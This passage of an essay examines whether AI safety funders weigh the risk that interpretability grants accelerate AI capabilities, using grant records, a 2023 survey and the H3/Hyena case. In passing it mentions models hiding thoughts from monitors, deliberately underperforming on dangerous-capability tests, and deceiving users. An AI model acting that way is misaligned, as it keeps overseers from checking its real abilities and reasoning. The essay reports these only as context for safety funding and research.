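- A rigorous understanding of one narrow part is better than a looser understanding of a whole model.
- The methods should be able to discover algorithms nobody expected, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
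- They should work on standard, widely used networks.
- They should have a plausible path to a full understanding of a network.
- With enough human effort, they should plausibly scale to that full understanding, so the work must not grow exponentially with the size of the model.

This list's preference for narrow parts keeps the near-term risk of spillover low, because an exact account of how an image classifier detects curves gives a company little it can use. The criteria about standard networks and full understanding raise the risk, because companies build standard networks and could apply the findings directly, and complete reverse-engineering could support the deliberate design that Olah had once hoped for. Those criteria matter just as much for safety, since an auditor also needs methods that work on the models companies release.

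Olah mentioned performance only as something to preserve. He wrote that researchers could reach the goal of a fully understood network by designing one that is easy to interpret, "provided it's equally performant and easy to train". Open Philanthropy likewise wanted honest AI to still do well on standard benchmarks.

Some of the questions Olah recommended also interest people who build models. He asked what happens inside a network at the sizes where models abruptly become better at a task, because a sudden change might bring a safety problem that smaller models didn't have. A company deciding how large a model to train would want to know this too. Another of his questions was how language models learn a new task from examples in their input, which Anthropic investigated the following year in its study of induction heads.

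Hubinger's 2019 account shows that Olah was aware of spillover. He may have thought that the grants were too small to matter, or that the benefits clearly outweighed the risk, but he gave neither reason in the brief.

### Christiano's comments and the grants

In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) welcomed the call, while noting that he was no expert on interpretability. He feared that a powerful AI would do something deliberately destructive. A reasonably complete account of how a model thinks would show researchers whether it was behaving well only because it was being watched. Even a partial account could give early warning and help settle arguments about how models will behave in new situations. Christiano accepted that a model trained not to show certain thoughts would learn to hide them, a danger Goodfire's critics later raised,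 but he thought many uses of interpretability would put less pressure on the tools than this kind of training.

Olah favoured narrow work, and Christiano favoured it slightly more. Christiano wrote that researchers almost never understood what was going on in any part of a network, so they should worry about that before scale. He thought that if they could fully explain small pieces, people could probably automate the process later and apply it cheaply even to the largest models.

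Christiano especially liked an experiment on an image classifier. Researchers had found a set of neurons that seemed to detect curves. When they switched the neurons off, the classifier's accuracy fell by 3.3%. Replacing the neurons with a handwritten curve detector recovered half of the loss. Christiano wanted replacements that work at least as well as the original, which he thought would be stronger evidence of understanding than anything else known about neural networks. He suggested allowing any efficient function as the replacement, not only one with the same layout as the original neurons.

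The ultimate goal of this approach is to write algorithms that people fully understand and that predict as well as the network does. For a large language model, such an algorithm would be the kind of readable program that Segerie later called dangerous. Christiano did not discuss that possibility or any other way interpretability might speed up AI. The near-term work he recommended, on tiny parts of small models, carries much less risk than achieving that goal would.

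Open Philanthropy went on to recommend $15,700,072 for projects from the call. It lists 23 recipients, of whom five worked on interpretability:

- David Bau at Northeastern University,
- Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia University,
- Ruth Fong at Princeton,
- Surya Ganguli at Stanford, and
- Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto.

Eight recipients worked on truthful and honest AI and seven on human feedback. Open Philanthropy did not publish how much each research direction received, but if all 23 recipients had received equal shares, interpretability would have received about $3.4 million.

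### 2023: a survey about a different kind of research

In *Two New Requests for Proposals* (November 2023), Ajeya Cotra announced two Open Philanthropy calls for research on what language models can do in the real world. One was for benchmarks of AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. The other was for studies and forecasts of the models' wider effects. Open Philanthropy expected the benchmark grants to be $300,000 to $3 million and last six months to two years. It said it was also willing to fund projects inside for-profit companies, as long as they spent the money on the project itself.

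Before the launch, Cotra wrote that she expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer. Good measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help developers improve architectures and training faster. She considered acceleration harmful, other things being equal, because the world was not ready for very powerful AI. But she believed the benefits were larger. The results could convince people that powerful AI was coming soon, if that was true, and would make it possible to write rules that require stronger precautions as models reach certain capabilities.

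Cotra worried that she might be falling for the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when several people can each take an action on their own that affects everyone. Suppose that ten funders are considering a project that would in fact do harm, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is

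1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The most optimistic funder decides for everybody, so a harmful project is likely to go ahead even though each funder is usually right. If the ten funders voted first and accepted the majority's view, the chance that at least six would make the same mistake would be below 1%.

Cotra's survey imitated such a vote. In September 2023 she emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She tried to include academics, employees of AI companies, policy specialists and people from MIRI. She sent everyone a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and a longer description of the projects she hoped to fund. She asked whether the calls would be good or bad overall, ignoring whether the money and time could do more good elsewhere.

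| Answer | Respondents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

People were less comfortable with the idea than these answers suggest. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, only 16 liked it, and 11 felt torn or found it complicated.

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favour. The assumption that respondents make mistakes independently is more doubtful. Of the 30 respondents, 25 rated their views on the subject as largely independent (4 or 5 on a five-point scale). But people in a small field read and talk to one another and may share blind spots, and a vote does not correct an error that most voters share. Some respondents also led organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, which might have made them reluctant to object.

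Nate Soares of MIRI answered "no idea", mainly because he doubted that the research would help. He thought that knowing what models can do was probably necessary, but that benchmarks might give people a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when dangerous capabilities appeared. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive, depending on what the money funded. He would have opposed spending $5 million to train frontier models on a wide range of games, but he thought smaller projects, in which researchers spend less than $1 million adapting existing models, would probably do more good than harm.

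Open Philanthropy's later grants from the benchmark call funded tests and were mostly near or below that size. It gave $1,045,620 to Princeton for a benchmark of AI agents in software engineering and $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon for one on web-based office tasks, according to Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* records another $1,052,500 for tests of whether AI agents can speed up AI research. A critic complained that at least two of the grants went to professors who also build agents. The survey asked whether to launch the calls, and a favourable answer did not settle who should receive the money or on what terms.

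Still, this is the clearest case so far of a funder being open to dropping a plan because of capabilities concerns. Cotra named the harm, asked people who might object, and would have treated a majority against the calls as a reason to stop. Their answers supported her plan.

### Whether interpretability ever had such a survey

Open Philanthropy has published no comparable survey about interpretability. The nearest thing is a remark Habryka added to his answer, saying he was less sure about generic interpretability research than about Cotra's calls. He was very uncertain whether such research was "cost-effective or even net-positive", though he guessed that it was. These are two separate doubts, since research can be net-positive and still be a poor use of money. His remark is also weak evidence of what the other 29 thought.

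The unilateralist's curse could also apply to interpretability. Any one funder can pay for the research, and every model-builder can use a useful finding once someone publishes it. By 2023, though, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had interpretability researchers, so the research would have continued without Open Philanthropy's funding. The survey would have been more useful in 2021, when the field was smaller and a funding call with Olah's name on it could help decide where young researchers went.

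The results of a survey would depend heavily on its wording. Cotra told people to ignore opportunity cost, which was reasonable for a funder that wanted to avoid doing harm. In a survey about interpretability, though, that instruction would have excluded Segerie's main objection, that too many people were already working on it. The survey could only have picked up worries about spillover and other direct harms, and respondents who thought the field harmless but overcrowded would have answered "positive".

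### 2025: stars, daggers and a few words on capabilities

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. The funder starred its favourite areas and put a dagger on those where it would set a high bar. It said it had chosen areas its evaluators knew well, and that the list did not rank what mattered most for AI safety.

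Eight of the 21 areas involve looking inside models or making them easier to read. Open Philanthropy's longer guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes what staff wanted from each area. Black-box methods, unlike white-box ones, use only a model's inputs and outputs.

| Area | Priority | What staff wrote about capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Some methods could raise a model's performance |
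| White-box estimates of rare misbehaviour | Star | Nothing |
| Activation monitoring (probes) | No mark | Nothing |
| Finding features | No mark | Nothing |
| Toy models | No mark | Nothing |
| Interpretability benchmarks | No mark | Capability benchmarks are an example to follow |
| Putting more reasoning into words | No mark | Projects should go further than companies already do |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | Applicants should ideally study how much harder frontier performance becomes |

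In the starred area on white-box techniques, staff favored practical results, as Nanda's team does. Applicants had to compare their method with the strongest black-box alternatives, and staff noted that steering with SAE features had not beaten careful prompting at reducing bias. In the area on finding features, staff wanted new ideas that address known faults of SAEs and warned against small changes that only improve a score.

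They also suggested using white-box techniques to bring out a model's full abilities in tests for dangerous capabilities. A model may perform below its real level, perhaps deliberately, and testers would then judge it safer than it is. A tool that overcomes this is useful for safety, but it also improves the model for anyone else who applies it. Staff acknowledged this, writing that strong versions could act as "transparent, understandable post-training capability augmentation". For instance, researchers might find that some of a model's weights contain only noise and remove them to improve its performance. The guide cites two earlier studies, one of them by Nanda and co-authors, in which removing such noise had helped.

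This passage plainly describes capability spillover in an area the funder was especially keen to support. Staff did not call the spillover a drawback, ask applicants to limit it, or request the comparison of safety and general ability that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

The area on putting more reasoning into words comes closer to a safeguard. Staff wanted models that do little reasoning inside the network and most of it in a written chain of thought, where people can read it. They asked for work "beyond the commercial frontier", meaning methods that go further in this direction than companies already have reason to go. This condition excludes projects that would happen without the grant. It also tends to limit spillover, because companies have less use for methods they have no commercial reason to develop.

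But staff also asked applicants to widen the gap between a model's performance with a chain of thought and its performance without one. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test when it can reason in writing and 40 when it can't. A researcher could widen the gap from 30 to 40 by raising the first score to 80, which makes the model more capable, or by lowering the second to 30, which makes it more dependent on reasoning that people can read. Staff wanted models that are very weak without written reasoning, but they also wanted that reasoning to be effective per word, so both projects would meet the criterion.

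Staff gave two reasons for the dagger on transparent architectures, and neither was spillover. They wrote that the topic had long attracted more interest than its prospects justified, and that they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones. They gave the same explanation for the dagger on conceptual work about AI risk, which has nothing to do with architectures. The dagger on transparent architectures is still the decision that most resembles caution about spillover, because someone worried about interpretability leading to better models would be particularly careful with proposals for new architectures.

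Open Philanthropy's criteria for new architectures show that staff expected these designs to lose performance. Applicants had to plan to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small public model, and to check that it was easier to interpret. Staff preferred applicants who would also analyse how much harder it is to reach frontier performance with the new design. A design that outperformed existing ones would have passed these checks easily.

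The lack of a general question about capabilities is more striking in 2025 than in 2021, because by 2025 Hendrycks and Mazeika had published their questionnaire, Soares had warned that successful interpretability might become dangerous, and an Open Philanthropy staff member had surveyed the field about acceleration. Open Philanthropy said it might ask applicants to connect their projects to its motivations, which concerned keeping human-level and superhuman AI safe, but it mentioned no similar check on whether the projects would help to build such AI.

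### Grants outside the calls

Open Philanthropy has also funded interpretability through separate grants, usually with a sentence or two of public explanation. Its entry for Atticus Geiger's research group gives the sum, the period and the planned activities, but not why staff expected the work to be useful. According to *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* on Longterm Wiki, a website that reproduces the funder's records, Open Philanthropy gave the company Leap Labs $230,000 mainly because an external technical advisor recommended it.

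| Recipient | Amount | Work | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, January 2025 | $1,557,000 | How training data and architecture shape a model's behaviour in new situations | Open Philanthropy, Longterm Wiki |
| Northeastern University, May 2024 | $1,095,017 | Interpretability of large language models | Longterm Wiki |
| Harvard (Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas), January 2024 | $1,000,000 | Interpretability, control and safety | Longterm Wiki |
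| Stanford (Christopher Potts), April 2025 | $743,500 | Interpretability | Longterm Wiki |
| Atticus Geiger's group | $737,000 | Research, course materials and mentoring | Open Philanthropy |
| Leap Labs | $230,000 | Interpretability methods for any kind of model | Longterm Wiki |
| FAR.AI (Alex Tamkin), March 2023 | $100,000 | A more interpretable network architecture | Longterm Wiki |

These seven grants total about $5.5 million. It is easiest to imagine capabilities spillover from the grants to FAR.AI and Timaeus. FAR.AI's project set out to design a new architecture, although architectures that are easier to interpret usually perform worse, as OpenAI later found. Timaeus wanted to understand how data and architecture determine what a model does in unfamiliar situations, which could also help people build models that handle those situations better. The only reason Open Philanthropy gave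 was that the research could lead to valuable uses in AI alignment.

Its grants have since become much larger. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and August alone accounted for $352 million. Recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It is also looking for founders of new AI safety organisations through *Project Tailwind*.

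The largest safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous alignment research. It is almost thirty times the combined value of the seven grants in the table. Timaeus merged into Resolution before the grant, according to Manifund (2026). Resolution will receive $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. It plans to use some of the money for small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs". That fits the distinction Habryka drew in 2023 between training frontier models and adapting existing ones. But Resolution did not say whether the funder required this limit on training runs, or whether the aim was to avoid spillover.

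Coefficient Giving justified its expansion by saying that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that the world isn't ready for it. If timelines are that short, spillover that might inspire a better architecture in ten years doesn't matter much, but a small acceleration now uses up a larger share of the remaining time. Bringing powerful AI forward by two months takes about 2% of a ten-year wait and about 8% of a two-year one. Coefficient Giving cited this urgency as a reason to make larger grants and approve them faster, and did not discuss whether any of the funded research might shorten the time left.

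### Possible reasons for the silence

Staff may have thought their grants were too small to matter. This is plausible for the early ones, since perhaps $3.4 million shared by five academics over two years is well below what Anthropic would pay one paper's sixteen authors over the same period. But the grants from Cotra's calls were of similar size, and she still took the danger of acceleration seriously enough to ask 47 people about it, so size can't be the whole explanation. She may have thought the two kinds of research speed up AI development differently. A benchmark gives developers a target and shows investors what a model can do, whereas somebody still has to turn an interpretability finding into a better model. That distinction would be reasonable, but neither Cotra nor her colleagues published it.

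In the public discussion of the 2025 call, one safety researcher made a related argument about alignment methods such as having AI systems debate each other. The researcher suggested that AI companies would develop these methods anyway if they improved the companies' models, and would otherwise ignore them because the case that they reduce risk was weak. The researcher later withdrew part of this claim. If it held for interpretability, a grant would cause almost no extra spillover, since companies would soon have found anything useful themselves, but the grant would also do little for safety. A funder that uses this argument to dismiss the harm therefore also has to explain why its money does any good.

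Trust in the people receiving the money explains even less. Open Philanthropy relied on trusted advice when it funded Leap Labs, but its 2021 and 2025 calls were open to strangers, and in 2025 it encouraged researchers who had barely thought about the subject to apply. Even a careful grantee can't control what others do with published results. For example, the designers of the Hyena architecture did not need Anthropic's permission to use its findings.

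It is harder to judge whether staff weighed spillover privately, though they would have had the expertise to do so. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from a training programme for safety researchers, names the two programme officers for technical safety as Jake Mendel, a former research scientist at the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Max Nadeau, who used to work on interpretability. The public grant notes are too short to show whether staff considered the question and decided it was minor, so the lack of any mention is almost no evidence either way.

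The calls' omission of capabilities risk is stronger evidence, because staff who wanted applicants to avoid certain kinds of spillover would have had to say so there. They did so for requirements as detailed as which baselines to compare against. Cotra's survey also shows that someone at Open Philanthropy was willing to discuss the danger in public when she thought it was serious. The simplest reading is that staff either considered the capabilities risk of interpretability research small compared with its benefits or did not consider it.

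Their written criteria fit the first possibility better. In both calls, staff treated performance as something that safety research should preserve, and in 2025 they described a possible gain from interpretability without expressing concern. That position makes sense for someone who believes that companies will adopt safe models only if those models can compete with unsafe ones. The argument is weaker for interpretability than for training methods, because a probe can check a finished model without competing with anything, and a company can use a discovery about architecture without adopting any safety measure.

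If Coefficient Giving weighs capabilities risk privately, it now does so with fewer people and in less time. It says that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's $160 million took six weeks.

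## Other funders: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and governments

Coefficient Giving now leaves decisions on most grants to an investigator and one approver, and two smaller safety funders also rely heavily on individual judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and a team of managers chooses its grants, most of them for work on AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises a few wealthy donors. Schmidt Sciences and the British government issue public calls with written criteria.

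### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795. Asya Bergal, who ran Open Philanthropy's 2021 call with Nick Beckstead, chaired the fund's team. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, an average of about $37,000, which is enough to support one person for some months. Longterm Wiki lists, for instance, a six-month stipend for an independent researcher to work on mechanistic interpretability and open-source tools for it.

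It is hard to establish how much of the money went to interpretability. When a reader asked the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) for a breakdown by cause, the fund replied that it did not have a good one yet. Each manager decides whether to estimate a grant's value with an explicit calculation, and the fund guessed that managers do so for 5% to 20% of grants. For most grants, then, managers probably had no figure from which to subtract the harm from spillover.

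In a 2023 online discussion, a would-be donor wrote that they would give the fund $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they weren't worried that AI safety mainly served to pay for advances in capabilities. If the donor meant it, this is a rare public case of somebody withholding money because of capabilities risk. But the donor objected to the whole field and its ties to companies such as Anthropic, and did not single out interpretability.

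Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, replied that he couldn't promise that a donation would do more good than harm. He doubted that any effort to improve the long-term future has more than a 60% or 70% chance of turning out well. He thought the most obvious way for the fund's projects to do harm was by advancing capabilities more than safety. He thought his colleagues were aware of this risk and probably handled it better than other large funders with similar aims.

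Zhang compared a funder's grants to many flips of a slightly biased coin. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. The total is +20 on average, and if the grants succeed or fail independently, the chance of a negative total is only about 2%. But grants that rest on the same assumptions tend to fail together. If each grant has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total for *n* grants is

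*n*σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Here *n* is 100 and σ² is 0.96. If ρ is 0.25, the standard deviation of the total rises from about 10 to about 50, and the chance that the whole programme does net harm rises to about a third.

Zhang named this correlation as a weakness in his comparison, along with the possibility that one terrible grant outweighs all the good ones. Interpretability grants are clearly correlated. If understanding networks helps builders more than auditors, that will be true of most of a fund's interpretability grants at once, so making more of them gives no protection.

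Another manager, who had recently done more of the fund's AI safety evaluations than anyone else, was less worried. This manager guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that contributes to it by accident. At that rate, even if all $12.16 million had gone to interpretability, it would have advanced capabilities about as much as $1.2 million spent on them directly. But the manager applied the estimate only to non-foundational research. Ambitious interpretability is foundational, and one general insight about how networks learn could help model-builders out of proportion to its cost.

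Both managers thought most capability advances by people connected with AI safety had come from those who set out to improve capabilities. They named training with human feedback as the exception. Zhang was also somewhat worried about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. Neither gave interpretability as an example.

Another participant pointed out that safety research can speed up AI even if no engineer uses the findings, because a lab that feels safer may push its models further. They still favoured funding promising alignment research, arguing that capabilities would almost certainly outpace alignment without it.

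Habryka, who also managed grants for the fund, was more pessimistic. He found it plausible that AI companies had captured the field of AI safety, and said he tried fairly hard to counteract this in his own evaluations, which by then were only a small minority of the fund's.

None of these managers described an application that the fund refused because of spillover. Zhang had raised concerns about some grants, but possibly none of those concerns were about capabilities. The fund had also dropped a few grants he liked, for legal or public-relations reasons. He acknowledged that it had not done a good job of tracking the harm from its past grants. The public list of grants that went ahead is also incomplete. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, reported that over 11 months, 25 grantees asked for anonymity and another 13, who received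 $529,819, asked that their grants not be reported publicly.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund must give a numerical estimate of the marginal utility of funding each organisation, meaning how much good the next dollar would do there. Donors give estimates too. The recommenders and donors then simulate many ways of dividing the decision between them, a method the fund calls the "S-process", for simulation. In the second half of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2021) expected to distribute $8 million to $12 million this way, and pointed applicants to the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the round's largest donor. One recommender from a round that distributed $9.6 million described four meetings of several hours each, and many more hours spent reading applications.

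A recommender who thinks an organisation speeds up AI can give it a lower number, but the resulting grant won't show the reason.

The effect of one worried recommender depends on how the fund combines the recommenders' estimates. One component of that process is a "synthetic mean recommender", which averages everybody's estimates with equal weight, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Suppose five of six recommenders value the first dollar to an interpretability group at 6, and the sixth, who fears spillover, values it at 0. The average is 5, so the group ranks below one that everybody values at 5.5 but above one that everybody values at 4. The sixth recommender has moved the group down the list but cannot veto it. In 2024 the donor also decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final sums.

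The 2025 round had three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), an organisation's total was the sum of what each track and the synthetic mean recommended. If two tracks recommend $200,000 and $100,000 for a group and the third recommends nothing because of concerns about spillover, the tracks still recommend $300,000 in total. A track with doubts can't reduce what the others recommend. This allows the unilateralist's curse, which Cotra had tried to avoid by polling the field.

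### Schmidt Sciences and the narrow aim of its call

Schmidt Sciences is the science philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who has also invested in Goodfire. Its 2026 pilot programme in interpretability offered $300,000 to $1 million per project over one to three years, and Schmidt Sciences said that signs of progress might lead to a much larger investment.

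Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer models away from it. It defined deceptive behaviour as saying or doing something that contradicts what the model internally represents as true or as the best action. Its examples include making statements that the model internally represents as false, expressing misplaced confidence, agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, and tampering with evidence.

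Schmidt Sciences explains this focus in terms of usefulness. Its *AI Interpretability* describes deception as an ideal target for interpretability tools, because they can examine what a model is thinking as well as what it says. The funder planned a contest in which some teams would have to find deceptive behaviour without knowing beforehand what to look for. In the call itself, it wrote that probes are currently the best method for detecting such behaviour, and that it wanted new methods to beat baselines that don't use a model's weights. It also welcomed negative results showing that ordinary retraining works better than interpretability. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had adopted similar tests of usefulness.

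A wish to keep a small pilot on one subject explains the topics that Schmidt Sciences ruled out better than fear of spillover does. Fear of spillover would explain three of the exclusions: improving the accuracy of a model's reasoning, distilling knowledge from models (often a way to build a smaller model that performs nearly as well) and capability elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities. Open Philanthropy had encouraged work on capability elicitation a year earlier. But Schmidt Sciences also ruled out three safety topics, which were general auditing techniques, resistance to attacks and forecasts of how models will generalise. It would accept any of the excluded topics if the project also assessed the effect on deception.

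The narrow aim may still reduce spillover as a side effect, because a lie detector gives model-builders less to work with than a general theory of how networks learn. But Schmidt Sciences hoped the new techniques would open up further uses of AI. It also cited as a promising result a method that trains models on a monitor's rewards to make them less deceptive, the kind of training Goodfire's critics opposed.

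Reviewers score proposals on fit, scientific quality, impact, feasibility, the team and cost. To meet the impact criterion, a project must either materially advance interpretability or change how people understand and manage risks. A discovery that mainly helped engineers design better networks could therefore qualify by advancing interpretability. Schmidt Sciences sets a stricter requirement in its larger Science of Trustworthy AI programme, which offers up to $5 million or more per project. Applicants must give a plausible argument that their work will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI, but they still don't have to estimate how much it might add to them.

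### Government money

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on interpretability, alignment and control, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. By the time the institute announced the first 60 grants, the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences also back the project.

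The UK government argued at the launch that solving alignment would remove lack of trust, one of the largest barriers to adopting AI, and maintain Britain's competitive edge. Ministers who want companies to adopt AI faster are unlikely to see a more useful model as a drawback of safety research. But the government also presented the project as a way to help safety keep pace with capabilities, which is close to the idea of differential progress.

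Reviewers ask whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants should consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies", but this comes under feasibility, beside the timetable and budget. Most applicants would take it to mean risks to the project, such as a failed experiment. Each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria, so a company could in principle apply its own spillover test or favour research it expects to use.

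Two answers in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) come closer to addressing dual use, the problem that the same research can be used for good or harm. Projects that investigate new threats are eligible if they are relevant to AI safety. Funders decide case by case whether to restrict publication. Both answers allow for caution about research that could help an attacker, and the second would apply after the institute had chosen the project.

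Some of the interpretability work that the UK AI Security Institute wants could also help model-builders. Its list includes lie detection that carries over to stronger models, sparse autoencoders that cost less to train, AI agents that diagnose and debug a model's odd behaviour, and steering that brings out abilities a model has hidden during a test. The institute explained how each would help with safety but did not discuss whether it could also advance capabilities.

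A more striking example is one of the three projects it showcased, in which Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. (Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had also funded Ganguli.) It is hard to predict which solution today's optimisers will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer results. The project will also test whether a change to the transformer's attention mechanism can "speed up convergence and improve performance".

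Faster convergence means reaching the same quality with less computation, which is a capability gain under any definition. The project is about training and only loosely connected to interpretability, but it shows that the criteria allow such gains. The institute received more than 800 applications and funded 60, or about 7%. With that many proposals, it could probably have counted spillover against applicants without much loss of research quality. The Long-Term Future Fund, which accepted 37% of its applications in 2022 and early 2023, had less choice.

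The UK AI Security Institute's smaller schemes include the Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for research on AI security topics such as misuse and cyberattacks.

### The funders compared

| Funder | Year | Sum | Share for interpretability | Written spillover criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million paid out | No breakdown in 2023 | None known, though individual managers weigh the risk |
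| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2021 | $8–12 million expected | Not stated | None known, though recommenders can include the risk in their estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot | 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million per project | All | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | 2026 | Up to $5 million or more per project | Not stated | None, but applicants must argue that the work reduces risk |
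| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Launched 2025 | £27 million for 60 projects | Not stated | None |

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers talked most openly about the risk of doing harm, but they relied on private judgement to assess it. The funders with the most detailed public criteria did not include capabilities spillover in them.

### Would declining a grant change anything?

A funder might reasonably decide that refusing an interpretability grant over spillover would achieve little, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spend far more on the same kind of work. The topics also overlap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* suggests that applicants short of ideas consult lists by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If a lab would soon make the same discovery, refusing the grant delays the spillover by a few months at most.

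As with Open Philanthropy's grants, the same reasoning also reduces the safety benefit, so it best supports funding research that labs are badly placed to do, such as independent checks of their own claims. Funding that work adds a safety benefit that would not otherwise exist, while most of the capabilities spillover would happen anyway.

The usual reply is that a grant also trains a researcher. Labs may not need an outsider's findings, but they need people who know how to look inside large models, and a stipend can turn a newcomer into someone they want to hire. Zhang gave this as one reason to worry about his own fund, since some of its grantees go on to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. He tentatively thought safety work there was good, but he was fairly strongly against taking other jobs at the big labs because he thought the spillover was too high.

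The manager who had made the tenfold estimate thought that grants could also reduce spillover into capabilities work. They knew of people who were interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic only because they wanted a reasonably secure job near safety and there were few others. A grant would have kept some of them out of those teams. Zhang agreed that this was true while the fund had only enough money for the strongest applicants. With more money, he would also fund promising people to build their skills, and he expected those grants to cause more spillover.

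The disagreement is about who receives the money. Let *q₀* be the chance that a person ends up in capabilities work without a grant and *q₁* the chance with one. Then *n* grants change the expected number of capabilities researchers by

*n*(*q₁* − *q₀*).

In an example with invented figures, 40 grants to people whom labs would already hire might lower each person's chance of working on capabilities from 30% to 15%, which takes six people away from that work. Another 40 grants to beginners might raise the chance from 5% to 15%, which adds four. A fund could therefore slow capabilities research with half of its budget and speed it up with the other half, even if every grantee worked on the same interpretability problem.

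A fund could check this by asking former grantees where they work and what they do there, which would be easier than tracing the influence of a published finding. It would still have to guess what they would have done without the grant, most naturally by comparing them with rejected applicants of similar ability.

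## Has interpretability sped up capabilities, and would the gains have come anyway?

Tracing a published finding into later models is harder than following a grantee's career, but one case is clear. After Anthropic published its study of induction heads in 2022, Stanford researchers drew on it to design two architectures, H3 and Hyena. People who fear that interpretability research speeds up capabilities cite these architectures as proof, while people who don't fear this point out that little came of them.

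### What the Stanford researchers borrowed

An induction head continues patterns from earlier in a text. If a text mentions Harry Potter and the model later reads "Harry" again, the head makes "Potter" more likely. A component in an earlier layer labels each word with the word before it, and the induction head finds a word labelled "Harry" and copies it. Anthropic argued that this mechanism explains most of what language models learn from the text in their input.

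Attention makes the search possible by comparing every word with every earlier word, which is expensive. If a text doubles in length, the number of comparisons quadruples. By 2022 several groups had tried to replace attention with a state space model, which reads the text once and keeps a running summary. At step *i* it updates its summary *x* from the new input *u* and produces an output *y*:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ
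yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

The computation state space models need grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but they predicted text much worse than transformers did. To find out why, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) tested two-layer models on two tasks that Anthropic's work had linked to learning from the input. In the induction head task, a special marker appears twice in a sequence of symbols, and the model must repeat the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer 2.

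| Design | Induction head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5 | 25 |
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100 | 100 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier designs lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing symbols that are far apart. They built H3 to have both. Like attention, it turns the input into three signals, Q, K and V. It then computes

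Q ⊙ SSM₂(SSM₁(K) ⊙ V),

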